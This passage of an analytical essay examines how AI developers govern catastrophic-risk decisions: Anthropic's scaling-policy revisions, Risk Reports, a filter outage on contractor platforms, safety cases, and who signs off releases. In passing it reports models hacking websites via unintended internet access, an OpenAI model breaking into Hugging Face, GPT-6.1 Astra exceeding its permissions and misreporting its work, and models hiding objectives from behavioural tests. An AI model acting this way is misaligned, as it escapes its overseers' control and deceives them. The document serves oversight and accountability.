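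Declaring either threshold crossed could therefore have done Anthropic enormous damage. Karnofsky felt great pressure to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities and that safeguards were on track. He doesn't think this pressure led Anthropic to make any unreasonable decisions.

His account deserves some weight because he was there, and because it's embarrassing for a company when an insider admits that its safety judgements were under commercial pressure. It also needs some caution, because he led the revision, had pushed for it for about a year, and was explaining why it was right, so the pressure he describes supports his own case. He also couldn't easily tell whether the pressure had affected a particular judgement, since people under pressure often find the convenient conclusion reasonable.

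Only some of this pressure came from secondary risk. Karnofsky also believed that a pause by Anthropic alone would do the public little good, because rivals would carry on and most people would think the company alarmist. He expected a long period in which Anthropic could neither show that its models were safe nor persuade others that they were dangerous. Someone who believes this may hesitate to declare a threshold crossed even if they give no thought to the company's interests.

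Months before the revision, Collman and colleagues argued as outsiders that developers had strong incentives to avoid estimating their risks honestly. They attributed the gaps in the frameworks to an unknown mix of honest mistakes, habit, motivated reasoning and cynicism. Karnofsky's testimony supports their claim about the incentives, but not the stronger suspicion that these incentives distorted Anthropic's findings.

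### When a company would declare

A simple model shows why the size of the consequence matters. It is an original illustration with invented numbers. Let *p* be the chance that a model has crossed the threshold, *q* the chance that outsiders find out about a crossing the company didn't declare, *M* what the company loses if they do, and *D* the cost of declaring. A company that cares only about its own losses declares when

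*p* × *q* × *M* > *D*.

Suppose the probability that a model has crossed the threshold (*p*) is 0.3, the probability that an undeclared crossing would be discovered (*q*) is 0.5, and the cost to the company if it is discovered (*M*) is 10. The expected cost of not declaring is then 0.3 × 0.5 × 10 = 1.5. If declaring means adding a filter, at a cost of 1, the company declares. If declaring means a long pause, at a cost of 20, it doesn't. More evidence of a crossing wouldn't change that second decision, because not declaring would cost only 10 even if the crossing and its discovery were both certain.

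Between those extremes, better evidence and better outside scrutiny make a difference. The company declares once *p* rises above *D*/(*q* × *M*):

| Cost of declaring | Chance of crossing needed if *q* is 0.5 | Chance of crossing needed if *q* is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | above 20% | above 10% |
| 4 | above 80% | above 40% |
| 20 | never declares | never declares |

In the model, a company can also benefit from a weak test, even if it holds an honest belief about the odds of danger. In the earlier example, passing an unreliable test lowered the chance that Heron was dangerous from 30 to about 15 percent. With *q* at 0.5 and *M* at 10, that lowers the expected cost of silence to about 0.73, so Larkfield would no longer declare even when declaring costs only 1.

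Harm to the public enters the formula only through what the company loses if people find out. But some staff would rather accept a pause than release something they thought might kill people. An employee who disagrees with a ruling can also resign or go to the press, which raises the chance of discovery. A company may also gain from declaring the threshold crossed, because it looks honest or because customers want a powerful model. But people who dread a pause may persuade themselves that *p* is low, so the formula describes a calculation that people often don't make.

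The formula also omits the option of rewriting the rule. A company that faces a cost of 20 for declaring a threshold crossed can change its policy to reduce that cost to 2, and accept some criticism for the change. In its effect on the company's costs, Anthropic's 2026 policy change resembled this, although Anthropic argued that the new rule would also be better for safety.

### What Anthropic changed

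Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 removed that language. According to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, published by the research organisation GovAI, Anthropic gave two main reasons for the change. A company that stopped alone would fall behind less careful rivals, and the severe consequences of crossing a threshold gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that one had been crossed.

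Anthropic's earlier commitment always allowed exceptions. Its first policy let it loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version let it lower its safeguards if a rival had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. Williams and Freund say the 2026 change moved the starting point. Anthropic used to start with demanding safeguards and could relax them if rivals were lax. It now starts with less demanding ones and strengthens them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic kept its existing protections, but defence against theft by governments became a recommendation for the whole industry.

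Anthropic still commits to delay in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match a highly capable model, it will delay until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs. If some competitors are close but cannot make that argument, the policy does not require Anthropic to delay. Anthropic made clear in version 3.1 that it remains free to pause anyway.

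Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research has changed several times. Version 2.2 had a lower threshold for a model that could fully do the job of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, and a higher one for a model that could dramatically accelerate AI progress. Version 3.0 kept one threshold, at roughly the higher level, for a model that could fit two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one year. Anthropic had promised that once a model reached the lower threshold, it would explain how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. Williams and Freund note that the company no longer makes that promise, though its regular Risk Reports may include some of the same information.

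Under version 3.4, a model can meet the threshold in two ways. The first is that it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is that AI progress has doubled in speed, or Anthropic expects it to, and automated research is a plausible cause of much of the increase. The new speed must be double both the rate Anthropic would otherwise expect and the fastest rate it has seen, without much help from AI, over at least three generations of models. The trend must also look likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

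Anthropic defines a doubled rate of progress as two years' progress in one. If computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each normally improve threefold in a year, what the company calls the effective scale of models grows 9-fold (3 × 3) a year. At the doubled rate, it would grow 81-fold (9 × 9) a year.

The July revision settled a difficult case. Suppose AI tools make research four times as fast, but a shortage of computer chips would otherwise have slowed progress to a quarter of its old rate. Overall progress would be no faster than before, so Anthropic wouldn't consider the threshold crossed on grounds of speed. It reasons that progress might continue at the old pace if the two effects keep cancelling out. This is defensible for a threshold meant to detect runaway self-improvement. But a company could hand over most of its research to AI without crossing the threshold, and progress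 might speed up suddenly if the chip shortage ended.

### What the lost consequence protected

Many critics accepted that the old promise was unworkable but still objected to losing it. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi thanks Anthropic for admitting in advance that it wouldn't keep the promise. But he thinks public anger at a broken promise was what enforced it. Aspirations, in his view, make a company more likely to act but are weak once it decides not to. He also fears that a company that no longer has to stop will spend less on the precautions that would have let it continue.

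Anthropic benefited from the promise while it lasted. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, accepted that he and others had presented the commitments as much firmer than they turned out to be. If the promise attracted staff and quietened critics but was never likely to cause a pause, it was effective secondary risk management, whatever its writers intended.

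A clear threshold had provided some of the lost protection. Chris Painter of METR worried that without one, danger might rise gradually, with no single moment that prompted alarm. Williams and Freund argue that a pause would have shown the public credibly that Anthropic took the danger seriously, and that a report in which the company admits high risk but defends releasing the model anyway won't get the same reaction. They disliked the change at first but came to prefer it to the alternatives. Keeping the promise to pause and using its escape clause would have rewarded Anthropic for arguing that it added little to the total risk, even when that was false.

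Karnofsky replied that the old policy had worked mostly because people inside the company all knew that a goal was public and that the company's leaders supported it. He expects embarrassment and poor performance reviews to keep people working towards the new goals, which are easier to achieve, but concedes that it's an open question whether this will be as powerful.

The dispute depends partly on how often Anthropic would have declared a crossing under the old rule. Suppose a model has crossed a threshold and would cause 100 units of expected harm. A pause would prevent 80 of those units, while modest safeguards would prevent 20. If the company would declare a crossing 90 percent of the time when doing so requires only modest safeguards, the new rule prevents 18 units on average. The old rule is better if the company would have both declared a crossing and paused more than 22.5 percent of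 the time. Karnofsky evidently puts that chance very low. Williams and Freund had also thought a pause unlikely, which is one reason the change worried them less than it worried others. A critic can agree that a pause was unlikely and still prefer the old rule, if the threat of one made the company prepare better in the years before a model reached any threshold.

### Two declarations that cost something

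Companies do sometimes declare thresholds crossed even when this burdens their customers and staff. In May 2025 Anthropic turned on its stronger protections against biological and chemical misuse because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. The protections included filters that sometimes blocked legitimate customers, and they required work from teams across the company. Nine months later, despite a large randomised trial, Karnofsky wrote that there was still no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Anthropic may well have adopted safeguards its model didn't need, which a company that always found its thresholds uncrossed would not have done.

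Anthropic had also made it easier to declare the threshold crossed. Version 2.2, which took effect that same month, removed sophisticated insiders from the attackers that the new security standard had to stop. The company argued that a novice was more likely to get dangerous help by getting around the filters than by using stolen weights, and that few employees could steal the weights anyway. That may be right, but some staff had understood the standard to cover even expert employees with permission to use the weights. Karnofsky thinks meeting that standard in the time available would have been unrealistic. Under that reading, declaring the threshold crossed might have meant a pause.

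OpenAI's decision on September 1, 2026, to place GPT-6 Astra at its Critical level for cybersecurity looks like a harder test. Stelling and colleagues read OpenAI's framework as committing the company to halt further development at that level. If a long halt had been certain, a company that cared only about its own losses would probably not have declared the threshold crossed. But OpenAI began releasing Astra to selected customers two days later, and kept its full cyber abilities for a small group of testers. Its framework detailed the security measures for the High level but not for Critical, so OpenAI had considerable freedom to decide how burdensome the declaration would be.

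Staying silent would also have been risky, because after an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face in July, few people would have believed that the company's best model was harmless. In the formula, *p* and *q* were probably both high. OpenAI may also have acted out of real concern, but we can't tell that apart from prudence using the public record.

Neither company had to hold back a finished model for months, so these cases are weak evidence of what either would do if it had to. Outsiders also see only the crossings that companies declare, so they would miss a developer that crossed a threshold without declaring it.

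## What safety documents prove, and to whom

Whether or not a developer declares that a model has crossed a threshold, its staff write down their reasons. The document can help them find faults in the model's protections, help someone decide what to do with the model, or help the company defend that decision later. One document can serve all three purposes, but each calls for different contents, timing and readers.

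An engineer looking for faults needs detail. If Larkfield's file on Heron records that the filters miss one in seven dangerous questions asked in Portuguese, she can fix them, but she can't act on a statement that the filters are "robust". The file can be private, untidy and full of guesses, as long as she gets it while there is still time to change something. It also helps if other readers know the system well or enjoy breaking it.

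To compare releasing now with waiting, the officer deciding on release needs to know roughly how likely serious harm is with the current filters, how much a month of repairs would reduce that likelihood, and what the downsides of the delay would be. The file has to reach him before Larkfield promises customers a launch date. One page on the most worrying result would be more useful to him than a list of 400 scores.

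Someone defending the decision after an accident needs dates, names and reasons that a court or a journalist can follow. The document must date from before the accident, because few people trust a justification that a company writes afterwards. Its intended readers may not see it for years. Larkfield's lawyer might want to leave out the Portuguese result, since it would prove that the company knew about the weakness, but the engineer needs it in the document.

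### System cards, safety cases and Risk Reports

A company publishes a model's system card at launch, after it has decided to release the model. The test results may have shaped that decision, but a reader usually can't tell whether a worse score would have stopped the launch. The card is more useful as a record of results, which outside researchers can try to reproduce on the released model.

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Engineers in nuclear power, offshore oil and military aviation wrote them long before AI developers did. A safety case breaks its conclusion into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. Larkfield might argue that a novice can't use Heron to make a known pathogen because the filters stop nearly all dangerous questions, only trustworthy researchers are exempt from the filters, and nobody can steal the weights.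 A critic can attack these claims one at a time. The structure also makes it easier to see how doubts accumulate. If the conclusion needs all three claims, and each has an independent 95 percent chance of being true, the chance that all three are true is 0.95³, or about 86 percent.

The people who write a safety case know its conclusion before they start. Karnofsky contrasts this with Anthropic's Risk Reports. A safety case exists because a company says it has met a standard, while a Risk Report is supposed to describe the level of risk, whatever it turns out to be. Anthropic also wants these reports to explain how abilities, threats and safeguards fit together, rather than only describe what a model can do.

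Risk Reports don't depend on a model launch. The August 2026 report covers events up to July 15 and includes two models that Anthropic uses internally. thezvi notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that one of them, Model 2, is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's strongest models at the time. Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) that Anthropic had no current plans to release it externally. System cards normally accompany launches, so without the Risk Report, outsiders might not have learned that Model 2 existed.

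In practice, these types of document overlap. The eight claims about misaligned models in the August report amount to a safety case, except that the argument can reach any conclusion about the level of risk. Williams and Freund value Risk Reports for their transparency but point out that the reports still rely largely on what the company says about itself.

### Eleven months without filters

In May 2025, Anthropic switched on protections against biological weapons. In the August report, it claims that a failure in these protections is very unlikely to have raised the real-world risk.

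Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité*, a French news article, reports that a software setting meant for internal use switched off the biological filters on the platforms where Anthropic's contractors rate its models' answers. The setting also stopped alerts from being logged, so nobody saw what the filters would have caught. The gap lasted eleven months and affected about 133 million exchanges and a pool of around 50,000 contractors. Outside vendors recruited the contractors, and many had checks too weak to keep out even an unsophisticated bad actor.

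Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 search all the exchanges for high-risk biological content, and it flagged 1,197. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming, which left 62. Staff read those 62 and a sample of 30 red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly worrying misuse, though a handful of conversations could have served harmless or harmful ends.

This is real evidence, but its strength depends on how often the search misses misuse. Suppose three contractors had seriously misused the platforms, in one conversation each. If Sonnet 5 misses 20 percent of such conversations, the chance that it missed all three is 0.2³, or 0.8 percent. If it misses 70 percent, the chance is about 34 percent. A reader therefore needs the miss rate to judge how reassuring the 62 harmless conversations are.

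Anthropic's stated uncertainty is broader than this. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* quotes the company's admission of "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". The February Risk Report came out while the gap was open, and its writers had not considered the contractor platforms as a source of risk. The same platforms also had a second failure. After an outside tip in April 2026, Anthropic confirmed that a few contractors had obtained access to Mythos Preview, a model it had not released to the public. Clubic reports that the access route had been open for several weeks, that it had exposed Mythos Preview for two of them, and that Anthropic closed it within 90 minutes of finding out.

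The discovery led Anthropic to correct its rating of the risk in February from "very low" to "low". This counts against the suspicion that the company decides its ratings in advance, since it raised one in response to new evidence even though doing so was embarrassing. But the correction did not by itself protect anyone. Work on the report helped to find the faulty setting only if staff discovered it while gathering material; if engineers came across it some other way, publishing the report only informed the public.

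The report's doubts about misaligned models are even harder to connect to a decision. Axios quotes Anthropic as saying it is less confident about Model 2 than in earlier assessments, because its most concrete tests no longer register improvements in what models can do. Anthropic used the model internally anyway. thezvi suggests several plausible reasons for not selling it, including that it may be specialised for internal work. Anthropic also said that its claims implied a very low risk of harm from misaligned models, but that it rated the risk "low" because it was less certain than before. As thezvi points out, one of its eight claims put the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment at "low", so the total could not have been "very low" anyway.

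### What the public can't read

Anthropic removes some details from the public versions of its Risk Reports, such as details about training methods and the organisations it works with. In its pilot report, Anthropic (2025) said it cut text that might help people misuse a model, or that might reveal commercial secrets without enough benefit to the public. Only the first kind of cut directly protects anyone outside the company. In the February 2026 report, Anthropic withheld a whole appendix, including its title.

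Outsiders can't judge a redaction without seeing the redacted text. In a review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) asked whether the redactions balanced the company's interests fairly against the public's, and whether any redacted passage mattered to METR's disagreements with the report. Anthropic had made five redactions and labelled four of them as protecting intellectual property. METR thought the labels were appropriate, although one passage was commercially sensitive rather than intellectual property. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that METR had seen the five passages, a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions.

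METR had less evidence for its review of the August Risk Report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relies solely on the internal version of the report and describes itself as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but made no redactions, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions. Members of the public have even less evidence, and must trust both the text they cannot see and the accuracy of the rest.

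Anthropic also had a copy of Claude Mythos 5 review the section on misaligned models, with access to internal messages, confidential documents and the company's code. The review took 24 minutes, according to Clubic. It rated the section as broadly honest but criticised one passage as more reassuring than the full facts justified, because a method for keeping certain research material out of training data had repeatedly failed. Mythos 5 is one of the models the section assesses for misalignment, so its praise is weak evidence. Its criticism is more useful because people at Anthropic could check it.

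Reviewers can get a document changed. After reviewing the February report's section on automated research, METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public text.

### The 2025 safeguards report

The strongest evidence that writing such documents reduces risk comes from Karnofsky, who worked on Anthropic's safeguards report. Anthropic wanted to explain to its board and the public why it believed the stronger protections it turned on in May 2025 met its own standard. The writers had to bring together information from many parts of the company. Karnofsky says this left them much better able to see the biggest weaknesses and which parts of the argument the conclusion depended on most.

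The report also affected decisions after it came out. Staff often have to decide whether to exempt a customer from the filters or change how the filters work. Karnofsky, who has seen many such decisions, says people often objected that the company would have to explain a change in its next update to the report. He thinks this discouraged changes that would increase risk, without ruling out any particular change.

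If Karnofsky is right, the report reduced primary risk partly because staff were thinking about secondary risk. They expected to have to justify themselves, so they were slower to weaken a safeguard. The same reluctance could delay a good change that is awkward to explain, such as replacing a well-known filter with a better one, but his account suggests that people could still make such changes if they had good reasons.

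His testimony is valuable because few outsiders could have watched these decisions. But he helped write the report, and he described its benefits while defending his own revision of the policy. He doesn't name a weakness that staff found by writing the report or a change that they abandoned. Anthropic would provide much stronger evidence by publishing, say, ten proposals to loosen the filters and what happened to each.

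The contractor platforms are a counterexample that he could not have discussed. The gap opened in the same month as the protections that the safeguards report defended, but Anthropic discovered it only after the February Risk Report, so writing the safeguards report did not reveal it. The pressure to explain changes did not help either, because it works only on changes that people know they are making. A setting had already exempted 50,000 contractors from the filters, so nobody debated whether they should go without them.

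Another insider, David Robinson, took a much darker view. He led the writing of the safety reports that OpenAI published with its major launches. In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* (thezvi), he explains that he resigned because AI companies aren't nearly careful enough, and he argues that fixing this depends more on their culture than on specific rules. He knew OpenAI's safety reports as well as anybody, and they did not reassure him enough to stay, though he is talking about companies in general and does not say that writing the reports was useless.

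### The Nimrod safety case

On September 2, 2006, a British Nimrod military patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, completed the previous year. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), an independent inquiry led by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, examined why the safety case had not prevented the accident.

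BAE Systems, which was responsible for the aircraft's design, produced the safety case for the Ministry of Defence. When BAE presented the work as finished in 2004, it had left roughly 40 percent of the hazards open and another 30 percent unclassified. It did not make this clear to the ministry's team, which did not find out for itself. The independent adviser, QinetiQ, supported the work without having read BAE's reports.

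The fire most likely started when fuel reached a very hot air duct in a compartment near the wing. Engineers had added the duct and the refuelling equipment to the design at different times, and nobody had properly considered their combined danger. The safety case covered fire in that compartment but classed it as improbable.

Haddon-Cave called the Nimrod safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". He concluded that careful work would have identified the danger and prevented the loss of the aircraft. He blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for some 30 years, which reduced the safety case to filling in forms.

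One accident can't show how often safety cases fail, because inquiries examine safety cases after something goes wrong, not when they prevent an accident. Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases but renaming them "risk cases" and making them short, easy to understand and produced by people who knew the aircraft. His findings are strong evidence that a long document can pass through several organisations without any of them discovering that it is unfinished.

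AI developers also argue from past experience. In its August report, Anthropic cites its experience with earlier models as partial evidence that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely. A new model may behave differently from the last one, whereas the Nimrod's record was at least for the same type of aircraft. But Anthropic also cites experiments in which researchers deliberately designed harmful training, an examination of how it trained the current models, and tests of their behaviour.

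thezvi has a more basic objection to the report, which resembles the complaint about the Nimrod. Anthropic lists eight ways in which a misaligned model might cause a catastrophe and argues that each is unlikely or that its safeguards would probably limit the harm. Because staff prepared for those eight, success against them reveals little about a ninth. thezvi also doubts that Anthropic would notice trouble. In one set of its evaluations, models had unintended internet access 141,006 times, and in three incidents they hacked real websites. Anthropic discovered this only when it looked back through its records after the events at OpenAI.

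### Paperwork that changes neither beliefs nor hazards

The Nimrod's safety case gave people confidence that its contents did not justify. In *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety* (2017), Andrew Rae and Rob Alexander describe this as a general problem, using accidents from several industries to show how safety activities can reassure people without giving them much information about the danger. The paper develops a concept from selected cases, so it can't show how common the problem is.

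Suppose Larkfield's officer is 80 percent confident that Heron is safe, and thinks a report has a 75 percent chance of being favourable. If a favourable report would raise his confidence to 90 percent, an unfavourable one must lower it to 50 percent, because 0.75 × 90 + 0.25 × 50 = 80. If he can't imagine a report that would lower his confidence, a favourable one shouldn't raise it either, though it may still reassure him.

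*Audit masquerade* (2024), by Ben Hutchinson, Sidney Dekker and Rae, analysed more than 300 corrective actions, the changes that safety auditors asked organisations to make, from about 70 audit reports. Most of the actions dealt with documents and management systems, and few dealt directly with serious physical dangers, so an organisation could complete nearly all of them and leave its workers facing much the same hazards.

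These actions are better evidence of what auditors pay attention to than of how many injuries the audits prevented, since a clearer procedure may prevent an accident too. AI developers also face different hazards from industrial workplaces. But an audit of documents would easily miss a danger like the one on the contractor platforms. An auditor could have read every policy on filters and found nothing wrong. To find the fault, she would have had to send a dangerous question through a contractor's account and see whether Claude answered it.

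### Claims that behaviour can't verify

Even that kind of test has limits if the danger lies in the model's aims. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that governments and companies increasingly want evidence that models have no hidden objectives, but testers mostly see only what models do under test. A model that hides an objective during testing produces the same test results as a model without one.

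In the earlier example, passing an imperfect test halved the 30 percent chance that Heron had a dangerous ability. If Heron could recognise the test and always hid the ability, passing would leave the chance at 30 percent. Ten more tests of the same kind would add documentation but would not change that figure.

Seth and Sankarapu call a safety claim fragile if independent people can't reproduce the check, or if the evidence is the wrong kind to support it. A fragile claim may still be true. They accept that behavioural tests are enough to show that a model has an ability, or to put limits on some kinds of bias, but they object to using the same tests to show that deception or a hidden aim is absent.

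Seth and Sankarapu reviewed 21 laws, guidelines and other governance documents, and discuss seven in detail. In all seven, at least some claims would require access that outside testers do not normally get. This result needs some caution, because they checked only 4 of the 21 documents against the original legal text, used secondary sources for the rest, and had to judge how much access testers could reasonably expect.

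Seth and Sankarapu's remedy is to add evidence from inside the model. One method is a linear probe, a simple classifier that looks for a pattern in a model's internal activity. They cite a study in which probes caught 95 to 99 percent of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1 percent of honest ones. If 100 of a million answers were deceptive, such a probe would catch at least 95 of them but also flag about 10,000 honest answers, so fewer than 1 in 100 alarms would be real. Outside testers also rarely have the access to a model's internals that a probe needs.

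One objection is that aviation and medicine manage well enough with tests and safety cases. Seth and Sankarapu reply that engineers in those fields understand better how things fail, and that physics and chemistry limit what can happen. The Nimrod safety case suggests that even this may not be enough, since its writers were dealing only with fuel and a hot duct. The second objection, which Seth and Sankarapu consider the strongest, is that evidence from inside a model might be just as fragile, because a probe can give consistent results and still track the wrong thing. They would therefore require three kinds of internal evidence to agree, and if the approach failed, they would want governments to demand less ambitious claims.

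This criticism applies to claims like Anthropic's that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely. Anthropic lists as a limitation of its report that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes. The criticism applies less to Anthropic than to a developer that relies on behaviour alone, because Anthropic also plans to use evidence from inside its models in its assessments.

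### Promises to the White House

Outsiders can at least check whether companies publish evidence that they kept their promises. In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made voluntary commitments to the White House, such as testing their models, reporting the models' limitations and protecting unreleased weights. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Jennifer Wang and colleagues, 2025) turned the eight commitments into a detailed scoring scheme and graded each company on its public disclosures.

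The average score was just over half. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent. Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, averaging 17 percent, and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

A zero means the researchers found no public evidence that met their criteria. A company could score zero despite excellent security if it kept the details from potential thieves, or score well despite poor security by describing it at length. Wang and colleagues want companies to disclose how they meet each commitment, in a way others can verify. Until they do, the scores are better evidence of what companies tell the public than of how careful they are. Robinson, who led the writing of safety reports at the company with the highest score, resigned because he thought the industry wasn't careful enough.

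## Who signs off, and whether they can refuse

The author of a safety report can describe a danger, but stopping the release is usually up to whoever signs.

Suppose Larkfield's officer has to sign Heron's file before the model goes on sale. The requirement may ensure that he sees the file, give him a veto if staff can't release Heron without his signature, or settle in advance who takes the blame if Heron helps somebody make a weapon. Seeing the file and being able to refuse can reduce the primary risk, but settling the blame mostly moves secondary risk from one person to another.

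Power noticed this last use in ordinary companies, and called internal control "a responsibility allocation system" as well as a set of checks. The section on allocating responsibility in OpenAI's document for its legal duties names companies rather than people. One OpenAI company is responsible for complying with a Californian law, and OpenAI's Irish company is responsible for complying with a European code. Regulators need this information, but an engineer worried about a launch can't learn from it whom she has to persuade to stop it.

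### Anthropic's officer, board and Trust

Anthropic's experts assess the risks and draft the Risk Report. Colleagues then look for weak methods and missing evidence, and the company usually also asks trusted outsiders for comments. The report and the comments go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for developing and releasing models. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust normally receive the report and the comments only after those two have approved the report.

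Many releases fall between Risk Reports, but the officer has a separate duty to approve relevant decisions about developing and deploying models. The officer also reviews major contracts, interprets the policy where it is unclear and monitors whether the work has enough resources. Anthropic doesn't specify in the policy what happens if the officer refuses and the chief executive disagrees, or who can dismiss the officer. If the chief executive can replace the officer with someone more agreeable, the veto is a much weaker check than it appears.

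In April 2026, version 3.2 of the policy gave the Trust more ways to get information. The Trust can demand an outside review of a Risk Report, and Anthropic needs its approval for the choice of reviewers. Anthropic must also brief the Trust regularly on training, test results and safeguards. None of these powers lets the Trust block a release, and a review would usually come too late to affect the decision it examines. Anthropic has a week after giving the Trust a report to send it to the reviewers, and then asks them to comment within 30 days. Their comments could therefore appear 37 days after the Trust first saw the report, after the chief executive and the officer had already approved it. Anthropic wants to move the review earlier. Even a late review could influence the next decision, and the two approvers may be more careful if they know the Trust can order one.

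The board and the Trust have a veto when marginal risk plays a major role in the decision to go ahead. Marginal risk is the danger a model adds to what rival models already pose. Any company could excuse a dangerous release by pointing to its competitors, so it makes sense to require more approval for that argument. But this also gives the chief executive and the officer a reason to argue that a model is safe in itself, since they can approve that argument without the board or the Trust. Like the old capability thresholds, the veto depends on people in the company admitting something awkward. Williams and Freund suggest a simpler trigger that would require the board to approve the release of any model above a certain level of ability.

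### Advisers and committees at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's staff write one report on what a model can do and another on its safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group reviews both, assesses the remaining risk and recommends whether the model is safe enough to deploy. The company's leadership can accept or reject that recommendation, so it can release a model against the group's advice. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them.

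The advisers are leaders from different parts of OpenAI, and the framework doesn't name them. The board committee is more independent of the business. In 2024 OpenAI announced that Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, would chair it, and that Sam Altman, the chief executive, was no longer a member.

It is unclear how many decisions the advisers see. In November 2026, OpenAI wrote that a model needs a safety review before it can move from research to internal use, and another before public release, but that the company's determinations "may be reviewed" with the group. That phrase may just be loose wording in a blog post. But if staff can choose what to send to the group, the people who most want a release may be making that choice.

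*OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team in July. OpenAI says the team remains. If the newspaper is right, the people who test for catastrophic risks and prepare the findings may now work for managers responsible for launches. But a reorganisation alone wouldn't prove that, and it could also bring testers closer to the engineers who can fix the problems they find.

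Google DeepMind gives the decision to committees. Under its February 2025 framework, which the company has since revised, a model that crossed one of the thresholds could go on general release only after an appropriate governance body had judged the safety case adequate. The framework also listed several internal councils that might review the company's plans. A committee can draw on more expertise than one officer, but it's harder to hold its members individually responsible for its decisions.

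### What a signatory needs in order to refuse

Larkfield's officer can make Heron safer only if he can really refuse to sign. He needs the authority to stop the release, and he needs to see the evidence against it, not just a summary by the team that built the model. He also needs time, because if the file arrives on Friday for a Monday launch, he can refuse only by breaking promises to customers. His pay and his next job shouldn't depend on signing. Outsiders need a record of his refusals, because if an officer has signed 40 files and refused none, the models may all have been safe, or he may have had no real choice.

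Anthropic and OpenAI meet some of these conditions on paper. "Contradicted" means the policy gives the role to someone who lacks what the condition requires.

| Condition | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Authority to stop | Stated for the chief executive and the officer; the board and Trust have a veto only in a special case | Stated for leadership; the advisory group recommends |
| Access to contrary evidence | Stated: internal criticism goes to the approvers with the report | Stated for the two staff reports; outside opinions are optional |
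| Time before the decision | Not stated for the two approvers; contradicted for the board and Trust, which usually hear afterwards | Not stated |
| Independence in pay and career | Contradicted for the chief executive; not stated for the officer | Contradicted for leadership; not stated for the advisory group |
| Public record of refusals | Not stated | Not stated, though the company has confirmed one |

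Independence is the weakest point at both companies. Anthropic bars outside reviewers and their managers from having a financial interest in the company or close personal relationships with anyone there, but it has no comparable rule for the people who approve the report. There is a case for letting insiders approve it, because they know the models better and somebody has to run the business. But a chief executive who is responsible for both revenue and safety can't be neutral about which should give way when they conflict.

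Anthropic does have several ways for bad news to reach people without going through the officer. At least 200 employees receive the full Risk Report. Staff can report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously, including to an executive who doesn't report to the officer, and complaints about the officer's conduct go to a group that includes a director. Anthropic also promises to protect staff who make these reports from retaliation. If it keeps that promise, an employee who finds a gap in the filters is in a better position than the ethics staff whom Ali and colleagues interviewed.

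### Approving an incomplete assessment

Anthropic has admitted that some of its assessments fell short of its own rules. Besides the tests that lacked basic techniques, it acknowledged in 2024 that its tests in one area were not designed to establish the sixfold buffer its first policy required. Staff relied on observation and rough predictions instead.

Anthropic replied that the missing buffer posed minimal risk because abilities were improving fairly smoothly. It thought its tests were unlikely to have missed much, and it had disclosed the missing techniques in its internal report on the model's abilities, so anyone who relied on the report could have asked for better tests. Anthropic doesn't connect these lapses to the approval of a particular release, so they show that it accepted incomplete assessments but not that an officer approved a dangerous model.

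A later case, closer to a release decision, came in February 2026, when Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its lower threshold for automated research. It admitted that confidently ruling this out was getting harder and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like. Although the ruling did not require it, Anthropic still wrote a report on the risk of sabotage, as it had promised to do for models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. It published the public version on February 10, after the model's system card. Whoever approved the release still had to rely on a judgement that the company itself found uncomfortable, and outsiders can't tell how much doubt would have stopped the release.

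### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

The clearest public refusal came on September 28, 2026, when OpenAI confirmed that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It didn't stay well enough within its assigned scope and permissions, and there were problems with how it reported its work to users.

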